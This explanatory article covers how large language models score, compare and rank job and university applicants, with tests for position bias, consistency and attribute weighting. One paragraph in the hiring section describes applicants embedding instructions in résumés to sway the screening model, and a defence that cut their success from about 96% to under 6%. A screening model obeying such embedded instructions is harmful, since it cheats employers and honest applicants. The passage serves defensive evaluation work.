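# Large language models as decision support in hiring and university admissions: how they weigh candidates, how consistent they are, and how to test them

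## What a language model does when it helps choose applicants

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Some employers and universities now give these models résumés, essays and transcripts and ask for a score, a summary or a ranking. This is decision support as long as a person keeps formal authority over the outcome.

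The model processes the instructions and the applicant's documents as one stretch of text and generates a reply, without applying a fixed formula for merit. The wording of the instructions, the order of the documents and anything the applicant wrote can therefore all affect the result.

### One application in a hiring pipeline

For example, someone applies for a job as a backend software engineer, one of 14 roles that *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) uses to test résumé screening. The job requires backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. The applicant's résumé shows three years of development work and all three skills. They upload it to the employer's applicant tracking system, which stores applications and moves them from stage to stage.

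Next, software extracts the skills, past jobs and dates and compares them with the requirements. Language models can do this step too. If the later stages use this extracted information, any skill the software misses is lost before the candidate is evaluated.

The model then receives the requirements, the screening rules and the candidate's evidence, and returns a judgment in the form the employer has chosen, such as a yes or no, or a score out of 100. The form can greatly affect whether differences between candidates show up. Roy and colleagues wrote weaker and stronger versions of the engineer's résumé and ran each one 20 times. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave the original an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing and rose to 81.2 when the résumé had three extra qualifications that the employer preferred. But when asked only whether to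 shortlist or reject, the same model shortlisted every version every time, so an employer who asked only that question would have seen no difference between the strongest résumé and the weakest.

The scores produce a shortlist, and a recruiter reviews it, usually on a dashboard, and decides who gets an interview.

The model is supposed to treat a résumé only as evidence, but some applicants embed instructions to the model in the text. Insiders can also ask the model to waive requirements they have no authority to waive. Roy and colleagues found that combining explicit permission rules with a clear separation between instructions and résumé text cut the success rate of embedded requests from about 96% to below 6%, though the effect varied between models.

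### One application in an admissions office

Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for a fall 2025 first-year class of about 7,000. Each applicant submits four short essays. Two people used to score every essay. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model now score each one, and the AI scoring includes a large language model that the university's researchers trained and tested. If the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Admissions staff make every final decision.

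*After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that the tool can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person averages two minutes per essay. The university expects to save at least 8,000 hours. That is plausible, since reading four essays from each of 57,622 applicants once, at two minutes per essay, would take a person roughly 7,700 hours. But a second person now reads an essay only when the first reader and the model disagree, so if both misjudge it in the same direction, nobody else will catch the error at this stage.

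At the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, an AI system screens applications before the admissions committee does. *AI will now read your medical school application*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that the system sorts about 5,000 applications a year into yes, no and further review. The committee then reviews 1,500 to 2,000 of them and offers about 800 interviews, so 3,000 or more applications never reach its review. Medical schools typically train such screeners on their past decisions. These tools need not be language models, but a language model in the same position would have the same power over which applications the committee reads.

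A model can also influence decisions without scoring applicants. Stony Brook University is testing model-written summaries of essays and recommendation letters. The summaries point out things an admissions officer should consider, such as an illness or a parent's death. An officer who reads only the summary will miss anything it leaves out.

### Why one judgment affects other applicants

Selection is an allocation problem because places are limited. When an employer has ten interview slots, giving one to an applicant leaves fewer for the others. Suppose a model adds five points for a professional certificate. Applicants without one keep the same scores, but those near the cutoff drop below it because others have moved up. The same five points make no difference to someone far above or far below the cutoff. A model's average error is therefore a fairly poor measure of the harm it does, which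 depends on how it scores applicants who are close together.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, treat one candidate as clearly better than another when the first has every relevant qualification the second has, and at least one more. That is a sensible standard for a test, because nobody can reasonably dispute the right answer. In most real choices, though, each applicant is better in some respects. One may have more experience and the other a better degree, and the answer depends on what the employer needs.

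Admissions is harder still. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that a selective university builds a class to meet several goals that often compete, so there is no objectively correct list of people to admit. In *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, a College Board survey by Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), 88% of colleges reported using holistic review for at least some applicants, considering academic and non-academic achievements together with personal characteristics.

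### Decision support and automated decisions

Many organizations that use these tools say people make the decisions, but whether that is true depends on what happens to applicants with low scores.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed they were using decision support. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, to which UK law attaches extra safeguards. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is not an estimate for the whole economy. If anything, volunteers are likely to be more careful than average.

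Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one of its case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as automated, even though the manager clicked the button. So a tool can support the manager's decisions about some candidates while making the decisions about others.

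At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, admissions officers in the 2021–22 cycle saw a predicted score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score came from an older kind of predictive model, not a language model. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first, but the university did not advance, eliminate or route anyone on the score alone.

### A general-purpose model and a configured product

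A recruiter can paste ten résumés into a chatbot and ask for the best three. An employer can also buy or build a screening product with fixed instructions, scoring rules and answer format, and with rules about who may override its answers. The two can behave quite differently even if they run on the same underlying model, so Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system. A good or bad result for a model under one set of instructions doesn't establish whether a product built on it is ready for use.

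Nobody outside the companies seems to know how common this use of chatbots is. Castleman and colleagues hypothesize that many government agencies and smaller firms use general-purpose models with little or no modification, and mention anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do so without their employer's approval. They note that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

### How many employers and universities use these tools

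The most reliable figures cover AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) explains that the survey covers 15 functions, including human resources. AI use is most common in three of the others, which are sales and marketing, strategy and IT. In the European Union, 20.0% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

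The best available source on AI use in hiring is probably *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American professional body for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. In that survey, 39% of respondents' organizations used AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in human resources. SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers, and it gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The share of all surveyed organizations that use AI to assess candidates is probably below 27%, because recruiting also includes other tasks. A SHRM forum recap (2026) lists writing job advertisements among the common uses, along with résumé screening and candidate matching.

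Other figures are much higher. The résumé company Resume Genius found that about 8 in 10 hiring managers use AI during recruitment, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Part of the gap may come from whom each survey asked, since a manager can use a chatbot even if the company hasn't adopted AI. Castleman and colleagues mention a figure of roughly 90% of employers, but only as an allegation.

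On whether software rejects people by itself, there are only vendor surveys and second-hand figures, and they disagree:

- In the Resume Genius survey, 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review.
- The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.
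- Kyra Wilson, a researcher quoted by the University of Washington in November 2025, cites a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject anyone without human review.

These surveys asked different people different questions, and all rely on what organizations say about themselves. The ICO's findings on actual practice give some reason to doubt the reassuring answers.

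Universities use AI in selection much less than employers do. In the College Board's July 2025 survey, 5% of colleges used AI to sort and process applications, 3% to analyze written materials and 1% to score them. More were considering it, with 19% considering AI analysis of written materials and 16% automated scoring. About 270 colleges answered these questions, so 1% is roughly three colleges. The College Board had contacted about 2,800, and those that replied may not be typical.

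Some research papers still repeat an older claim that about half of admissions offices already used AI by 2023. The paper by Lee and colleagues is one of them, and it attributes the claim to industry surveys. One such survey, *8 in 10 Colleges Will Use AI in Admissions by 2024*, from the online magazine Intelligent, found that 73% of respondents whose schools used AI in admissions said it reviewed letters of recommendation. That is very hard to reconcile with the College Board's 3%, which is more reliable because the College Board described its sample and questions.

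Its numbers are already becoming dated, though, because they describe the cycle before Virginia Tech introduced its essay reader. By January 2026, admissions departments across the country were turning to AI for essays and transcripts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). Other universities have refused, including the University of Southern California, which states in *Humanizing the Admission Process* that its review is entirely human. None of these figures, for either sector, separates language models from other kinds of AI.

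### Four questions for a tester

Few organizations seem to check how well their tools work. In SHRM's survey, 56% said that they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments at all. Someone who wants to test a screening tool has four things to find out:

1. What does the model weigh, and how heavily? The tradeoff weight of an attribute is how far the judgment moves when that attribute changes and everything else stays fixed.
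2. Does it repeat itself when it gets the same input again?
3. Does it pick the better candidate when one of them clearly is better?
4. Does it treat groups alike, for example men and women with the same qualifications?

Advocates of these tools tend to talk about the second question, consistency. A consultant to the Zucker School told the AAMC that the same inputs will always give the same outputs, but that is not safe to assume for language models. Roy and colleagues set the randomness control to zero and still ran each résumé 20 times to account for variation between calls. Even perfect repetition would settle only one of the four questions. Ranking applicants alphabetically, for example, gives the same result every time without considering their qualifications. Similarly, a lottery treats men and women alike but picks the better of two candidates only half the time.

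An invented example shows that how a model weighs qualifications, whether it is consistent, and whether it picks the better candidate are separate questions. Helen and Martin apply for the same job as a payroll clerk. Helen has six years of experience, and Martin has two years and a professional certificate. A tester submits the pair 20 times, and the model picks Martin every time. The tester then raises Martin's experience to six years, which makes him clearly the better candidate, and the model picks him again. Finally, the tester returns to the original pair and adds to Helen's experience one year at a time. The model switches to her only when she reaches twelve years, so the certificate appears to count for as much as about ten years of work. This seems to answer the first question clearly, though the employer may find that weighting absurd.

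Finally, the tester restores the original résumés and swaps the two names. Martin now has the six years of experience and Helen has the certificate, and the model still picks Martin.

The model has failed the fourth test, which also casts doubt on its results in the others. Some of the weight it seemed to give the certificate was really given to a man's name. Its correct choice of the better candidate also proves little, because that candidate happened to be Martin. The tester has to run both tests again with the names swapped.

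## Choosing the form of the question: yes or no, score, checklist, comparison or ranking

Before testing a model on those four questions, someone has to decide what kind of answer it should give. This determines which differences between applicants the employer can see. Roy and colleagues tried six decision interfaces, or forms of answer, on the same set of résumés:

- **Binary:** shortlist or reject.
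- **Ordinal:** a suitability category from 1 to 5.
- **Scalar:** a suitability score from 0 to 100.
- **Checklist:** for each qualification, whether the résumé shows it, lacks it or leaves it unclear.
- **Pairwise:** the stronger of two candidates, or a tie.
- **Listwise:** a ranking of four candidates.

With a yes-or-no question, a score or a checklist, the model judges one applicant at a time. A comparison or ranking puts several applicants into the same prompt, so the order in which they appear can affect the result.

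### The same résumés, judged one at a time

Roy and colleagues started with 14 job descriptions from five sectors of the Indian labor market: IT, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, they had a language model write a baseline résumé that met only the required qualifications. They then picked three required and three preferred qualifications. Removing each combination of the three required ones gave seven weaker versions, and adding each combination of the three preferred ones gave seven stronger versions. With the baseline, there were 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés in total. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each résumé 20 times.

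This design is useful because the researchers know in advance which version should do better. The right answer is still open to some dispute. Fifteen experts from the relevant fields compared baselines with edited versions, and about 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order.

The table gives the percentage of the 14 jobs for which a model's average judgment fell, as it should, after the researchers removed required qualifications. The first figure in each cell is for one missing qualification and the second is for three.

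| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 / 36 | 64 / 71 | 86 / 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 / 86 | 93 / 100 | 79 / 100 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 / 14 | 43 / 71 | 79 / 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 / 79 | 79 / 93 | 100 / 100 |

Scores from 0 to 100 were generally the most sensitive, except that DeepSeek did better on the five-point scale when only one or two qualifications were missing.

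The measure somewhat favors fine scales because it counts any fall in the average, whether half a point or 20 points. Even a score that drifted at random would move in the right direction in up to half of the jobs. When the researchers added a single preferred qualification, Nemotron's score rose in 8 of 14 jobs, which is hardly better than chance. But with three required qualifications missing, all four models' scores fell in 13 or 14 of the 14 jobs, which chance can't explain.

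MiniMax's yes-or-no answers missed even serious gaps. It kept shortlisting the backend engineer from the previous section without three required skills, which is wrong if the employer really requires them. Yes-or-no answers also barely changed when candidates had extra preferred qualifications, but this is less worrying. The baseline candidate already met every requirement, and a model that shortlists that candidate every time can't shortlist a better version more often.

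Models don't always shortlist everyone. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that most of nine open-weight models did, but this was defensible because every résumé met all the mandatory criteria. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on applications of varying quality and found an overall shortlisting rate of 56%. A yes-or-no question can therefore work for removing clearly unqualified applicants, if someone first checks that the model does reject them.

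A yes-or-no question is a poor choice for finding out what a model rewards. Roy and colleagues tested whether the three required qualifications for a job had unequal effects on the model's judgment. They detected unequal effects in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model using scores, but in only 15 using yes-or-no answers.

### Scores need a cutoff for each model

To turn scores into a shortlist, an employer has to set a cutoff. Roy and colleagues found the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. A score of 65 would therefore mean "shortlist" with MiniMax or Nemotron, but "reject" with DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. An employer that switched models and kept the old cutoff could reject many more applicants without intending to.

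Even the best cutoff didn't always make the scores match the decisions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of shortlisting decisions and the share of rejections that the cutoff reproduces. It was 98.7% for Nemotron and 91.8% for MiniMax, but only about 80% for the other two models. For those two, asking for a score and asking for a decision are to some extent different tests.

Agreement with the model's own decisions is also a weak reason to adopt a cutoff, because those decisions may be too lenient. MiniMax's cutoff of 53 would let through the engineer who scored 59.5 despite lacking three required skills. It would be better to set the cutoff against experienced recruiters' decisions on a sample of applications for the same job. Roy and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating on the specific job, perhaps through a small pilot.

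A wide scale helps only if the model uses its full range. In *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado asked 22 language models to rate CVs from 1 to 10. The average was 8.65 for CVs with female names and 8.61 for those with male names. If most applicants get an 8 or a 9, the employer has to choose among many who are nearly tied.

Some evidence also suggests that a scale with more points is not always better. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated 150 items from general language tasks on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. There are two reasons to doubt the apparent conflict with Roy and colleagues. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on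 every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, which made even their shortest scale much finer than five fixed categories. The two findings also concern different things, since a score can respond to small changes and still be far from what a person would give.

An employer also can't convert scores from one scale to another by multiplying. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on different scales to a common range and checked whether the model had given the same item the same score each time. Agreement was around 0.95 for tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as detecting toxic language, but 0.74 for judging answers to open-ended questions. Judging a résumé is probably somewhere in between, so an employer shouldn't treat a 4 out of 5 as an 80 out of 100.

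### Checklists show the grounds, with errors

With a checklist, the model assesses each qualification and the employer applies its own rule to the results, such as rejecting candidates who lack a license. A recruiter can check each entry against the résumé much more easily than an overall score such as 68.

In Roy and colleagues' test, all four models reliably detected added preferred qualifications but were much less reliable at detecting missing required ones. DeepSeek detected 87% of the missing requirements and MiniMax only 26%, so an employer using MiniMax's checklist to enforce its requirements would miss about three out of four gaps. One possible reason is that the rest of the résumé makes the missing skill seem likely. For example, someone with three years of backend work probably knows SQL, even if the résumé doesn't mention it.

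MiniMax's scores fell in 13 of the 14 jobs when three required qualifications were missing, so their absence affected the model's overall judgment even though its checklist mostly failed to show it. An employer could ask the model to copy out the passage that supports each item it marks as present. A text search can then confirm that the passage exists, and a recruiter can judge whether it shows the skill.

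### Comparisons and position bias

Comparing applicants directly forces the model to separate those whose scores bunch together, and it removes the need for a cutoff. But a choice between two candidates can look more decisive than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models judged pairs of good answers to 29 general tasks. The models regularly picked winners, even though the answers in a pair, when scored separately, differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other.

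Comparisons may also be easier to game. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) showed that irrelevant features a model favors can reverse its choice between two texts, while scoring each text separately was more robust. If the same holds for résumés, superficial polish would help applicants more in a direct comparison than in separate scoring.

The best-documented problem is position bias, a tendency to favor a candidate because of where they are listed. All four models tested by Roy and colleagues picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second than when it came first. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order, but this follows only if ties were rare, because the models could declare a tie.

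The same thing happened in lists of four. Roy and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders, and overall the strongest résumé was the most likely to be ranked first. Its chances were best when it was listed last and fell the closer it was to the start of the list.

Most other studies of hiring found the opposite. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and collected 30,690 usable decisions. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models favored the first position, and one, an experimental Gemini reasoning model, favored the second. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models also chose A slightly more often, 52.3% of the time, so labels can have their own effect.

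*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) reports that Rozado found a smaller advantage for the candidate listed first, 57.2%, across 12 kinds of favorable decision, including promotion and admission to an elite university. The advantage was much weaker or absent when the model chose someone for an unfavorable outcome such as a layoff, so the order of candidates matters more when an employer asks whom to keep than when it asks whom to lay off.

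Newer models are still affected by the order in which candidates are listed. Chen and Xiao found that models mostly chose the first of two nearly identical résumés when they had to pick one. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates, with ties allowed, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places. That effect was small but at least as large as any effect of race they measured in the rankings.

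In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' selections shifted toward the top of the list as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly through it. Reversing the option numbers didn't remove the pattern, so it came mainly from the order of the options. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model given lists of 15 résumés did well when the matching résumé came first and showed severe position bias overall. These results give little reason to trust a ranking of 100 applicants from a single prompt.

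### Why the studies disagree about direction

One possible explanation is the quality of the applicants. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three small models, now old, on résumés from four quality levels. The models favored the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weak, though the level at which they switched varied by model. Rozado's CVs averaged more than 8.6 out of 10, so they would count as strong, while many of Roy and colleagues' résumés lacked something the job required. The explanation fits fairly well but not completely, because the last place in Roy and colleagues' lists was also best when the résumés differed in added preferred qualifications.

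The difference in quality between the candidates could also matter. Rozado's CVs were similar in quality, while in Roy and colleagues' pairs one résumé was better by design. Position should matter more when candidates are close in quality, but that doesn't explain why the favored position would change from first to second.

The layout of the prompt is perhaps the most promising explanation of why models sometimes favor the first option and sometimes the second. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose between two summaries of a news article. They put the article before the summaries in half of the tests and after them in the other half. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the model favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article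 came first and the second when it came last. The position of the job description might have the same effect in hiring, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on résumés.

Differences between models are unlikely to fully explain why the two studies found different biases. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B. In Roy and colleagues' comparisons, it favored the second résumé. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, it favored the first summary when the article came first, and showed little preference when the article came last. The direction of the bias therefore isn't fixed for that model. A tester should measure it with the employer's exact prompt, job and type of applicant, and again after changing any of them.

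Upgrading to a better model may not help either. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that order effects became rarer as models got larger, but Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors.

### What an average can conceal

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of résumés, each with one clearly stronger candidate. The tester submits every pair in both orders and doesn't allow ties. The stronger candidate wins 90 times when listed second and 40 times when listed first. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what Roy and colleagues found for the models most affected by order.

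Average accuracy is (90 + 40) / 2, or 65%, but this average doesn't show how many of the stronger candidates win regardless of order.

The model picks the stronger candidate in both orders in only 30 to 40 of the 100 pairs. The number can't be more than 40, because the stronger candidate won only 40 pairs when listed first. It can't be less than 30, because the stronger candidate lost 60 pairs when listed first and 10 when listed second, so at most 70 pairs include a loss.

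The rest of the arithmetic is more encouraging:

| | If 40 pairs are won in both orders | If 30 pairs are won in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger candidate wins in both orders | 40 | 30 |
| Weaker candidate wins in both orders | 10 | 0 |
| Winner depends on the order | 50 | 70 |

When the model picks the same person in both orders, it is right 80% to 100% of the time. However, it picks the same person in only 30 to 50 of the 100 pairs. In the other 50 to 70, its choice depends on which candidate appears first. The 65% average doesn't separate these two groups, so the report should give the number of pairs in which the model was right both times, wrong both times, or changed its answer.

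### Remedies and what they cost

Randomizing the order is easy and keeps any applicant from gaining a systematic advantage from, for example, alphabetical order. But each applicant's result still depends partly on chance. In the example above, the employer would get the wrong person 35% of the time.

Submitting each pair of candidates in both orders is better, since it shows which decisions are arbitrary. If a model always picks whoever comes first, each candidate wins once and averaging the results gives a tie. The employer then needs another way to decide, such as a recruiter's judgment.

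The equivalent for lists is to rotate the order so that every candidate appears once in every position. Four candidates need four orders instead of 24, and ten need ten instead of more than 3.6 million. Simple rotation keeps mostly the same candidates next to each other, so it won't remove any effect of following a strong applicant. The tester should also rotate labels such as A and B independently of position, given the slight preference for "Candidate A".

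Another remedy is to allow ties. When allowed to, seven of the nine models Chen and Xiao tested declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons between nearly identical résumés. Allowing ties also matters for audits, because forced choices can create apparent differences between ethnic groups. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study used ties sensibly, always tying candidates whose applications were identical in substance and never tying those in lists of varying quality. But Roy and colleagues still found strong position bias in pairwise comparisons that allowed ties.

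Zarei and colleagues found that a tie option could make a model's judgments less consistent. When they added it to a simple request for the better summary, disagreement between the two orders increased in six of eight settings, often because the model declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The option worked much better when the model first wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion. Together, the tie option and the written analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either. But the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, so an employer with ten places to fill would still have to make most of the close decisions.

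Some of these ties may conceal a real preference. *Utility Engineering* suggests that models use position to express indifference when they have to choose. Yin and colleagues show that this isn't always so, and they illustrate it with a calculation. If a model values one résumé at 5.0 and another at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever is listed first, the one listed first wins in both orders, which looks like indifference. But if the value of the résumé listed first also varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, the better résumé wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second. It wins 62.5% of the time overall, so its small advantage becomes visible.

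Yin and colleagues therefore recommend asking many times with the model's randomness setting turned up, presenting the two candidates in both orders. This recovers weak preferences, but telling a candidate chosen 62.5% of the time from one chosen 50% of the time, with reasonable confidence, takes about 120 calls per pair. That is worthwhile for research but probably excessive for an employer, who could have a recruiter read the two résumés instead.

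The main limit on comparisons is the number of calls they require. The table assumes 40 applicants and one call per judgment. Repeating each call to allow for variation between runs multiplies every figure by the number of runs.

| Form | Calls for 40 applicants | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 40 | Removing clearly unqualified applicants |
| 1 to 5 | 40 | Rough sorting before recruiters read the applications |
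| 0 to 100 | 40 | Ordering a large pool, with a cutoff set for that model and job |
| Checklist | 40 | Jobs with firm requirements that a recruiter can verify |
| Pairwise, both orders | 1,560 | Close decisions between a few candidates |
| Listwise, ten groups of four, rotated | 40 | Comparing small groups; gives no ranking across groups |

Yes-or-no questions, scores and checklists avoid position bias between candidates only if each résumé gets its own call to the model. If a recruiter pastes ten résumés into one prompt and asks for ten scores, the order of the résumés can again affect the results.

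Combining forms is often sensible. An employer could score all 40 applicants separately and then compare only the eight closest to the cutoff. Those eight make 28 pairs, or 56 calls if each pair is compared in both orders. With the 40 scoring calls, the total is 96, while comparing all 40 applicants in pairs would take 1,560. Recruiters would then read the pairs in which the winner changed with the order.

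## Measuring how the model trades one qualification against another

After choosing the form of answer, the tester can measure which factors the model weighs and how heavily. Raising one candidate's experience year by year, as in the example of Helen and Martin, gives only one exchange rate, for one pair of people. The tester would have to repeat the process for degrees, skills or pay, and still wouldn't learn whether a certificate counts for more in a beginner than in a veteran.

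Economists and psychologists get around this by varying several attributes at once. They write profiles of many fictional candidates, collect a judgment on each, and use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduce the judgments. An experiment that varies the attributes independently has a factorial design. When the judge sees whole profiles built this way, researchers often call the study a conjoint experiment.

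In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied the method by having Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score fictional freelance developers against fictional projects, in 172,800 combinations. All five authors work for Malt, the European freelance marketplace whose data they used, and they chose this model partly because Malt was already using it, so they had some interest in the outcome. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model by now, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current products.

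### Choosing attributes and levels

An attribute is anything that can differ between candidates, such as experience. Its levels are the values the tester gives it, such as one, five and nine years. Every project in the Malt study specified JavaScript or TypeScript with Node.js (software that runs JavaScript on a server), at least five years of experience and a rate of €400 a day. The freelancers differed in skills, experience, daily rate, record on the platform, working arrangements, education, and the size and industry of a past employer. Their first names also signaled sex and ethnic origin.

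The results depend heavily on which levels the tester chooses. On a 10-point scale, Gemini scored a freelancer with one year of experience 2.25 points lower than one with the required five years, but scored a freelancer with nine years only 0.07 points higher. That is a difference of about 0.56 points per year below the requirement and less than 0.02 per year above it. A test with only two levels couldn't have shown that the value of a year of experience varies.

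Pay is an even better example. The model penalized rates both above and below €400 by 0.3 to 0.6 points. A tester who tried only €300 and €500 would have seen a difference of at most about 0.3 points and might have concluded that pay hardly mattered.

The levels compared also determine which attribute looks most important. Experience had the largest effect in this study partly because one year is so far short of five. The penalty would probably have been much smaller if the least experienced freelancers had worked for four years. A claim that a model gives more weight to experience than to skills therefore means little without the levels tested.

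### Varying the attributes independently

Qualifications are correlated in real applicant pools. For example, experienced freelancers tend to have completed more projects, so real applications alone may not show whether the model rewards experience or completed projects.

AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) show in *Need or Reputation?* how such bundles can mislead. They had models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. Three large models favored researchers from the Global South, but the preference was weak or absent when both researchers came from countries with equal national income. The models were mostly responding to income, which a tester who varied only the region would have missed.

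A full factorial design avoids this by including every combination of levels. Hoffmann and colleagues report 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 projects, which make 172,800 pairs. The levels they list would multiply to 21,600 profiles, so they may not have crossed one of the attributes with the rest. But a full factorial design also produces some odd combinations, such as a freelancer with one year of experience and a long, excellent record on the platform. The researchers accept this because they want to isolate each attribute's effect, and they don't claim that their profiles resemble the real population.

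A smaller experiment is enough for an employer. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) used five attributes with two levels each, which gives 32 profiles. He ran each profile ten times, so a complete hiring experiment took 320 calls per model. With more attributes, the tester can use a random sample of the combinations, but the estimates of how attributes interact will be less precise.

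Hoffmann and colleagues scored each profile separately. They asked for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10 and averaged three runs per pair, making more than 500,000 calls in total. Only about 2.5% of the pairs got different scores across runs. They acknowledge that this question may lead a model to consider things other than suitability, such as whether the freelancer would accept the job.

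### From scores to weights

If the model gives scores, the tester fits this equation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_k x_k + \varepsilon$$

Each $x$ describes one attribute of the candidate, for example 1 for a certificate and 0 for none. Each $\beta$ is the tradeoff weight of the corresponding attribute, in points. The constant $\alpha$ is the score of a candidate whose $x$ values are all zero, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the weighted sum does not explain.

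Suppose a model gives four payroll clerks these average scores (the numbers are invented):

| | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of experience | 60 | 66 |
| Six years of experience | 72 | 78 |

Four more years of experience add 12 points, or 3 points a year, and the certificate adds 6. Dividing 6 by 3 gives the exchange rate, which is two years of experience per certificate.

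In a balanced design like this, the regression weight is just a difference between averages. To find the effect of a degree, Chupilkin compares profiles with and without one at each of the 16 combinations of the other four attributes, and then averages the 16 differences:

$$\text{effect of a degree} = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{c=1}^{16} \left( \text{mean score with degree}_c - \text{mean score without}_c \right)$$

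He then averages the result over the models.

Now suppose that the clerk with six years and a certificate scores 74 instead of 78. The certificate still adds 6 points for someone with two years of experience, but only 2 points for someone with six. This is an interaction, and the tester can detect it by adding the product of the two attributes to the equation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \gamma\, x_1 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

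If $x_1$ is 1 for six years and 0 for two, $\gamma$ is −4 in this example. When an interaction is large, the tester should report a separate exchange rate for each kind of candidate, because an average would not describe any of them well.

### From choices to weights

If the model picks one of two candidates, there is no score to add up. The tester models the probability of a choice instead:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V}}, \qquad V = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k \left( x_{k,A} - x_{k,B} \right)$$

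$V$ is the model's total preference for A over B. When $V$ is zero, the model is equally likely to choose either candidate. Suppose a certificate has a weight of 0.8 and each year of experience has a weight of 0.2. If A has two years of experience and a certificate, and B has six years and no certificate, then $V$ = 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, so B's four extra years exactly offset A's certificate.

If A is always the candidate listed first, the constant $\beta_0$ captures position bias. With $\beta_0 = 0.5$, the model would choose A about 62% of the time even when the two candidates' qualifications balance. This is another reason to submit every pair in both orders.

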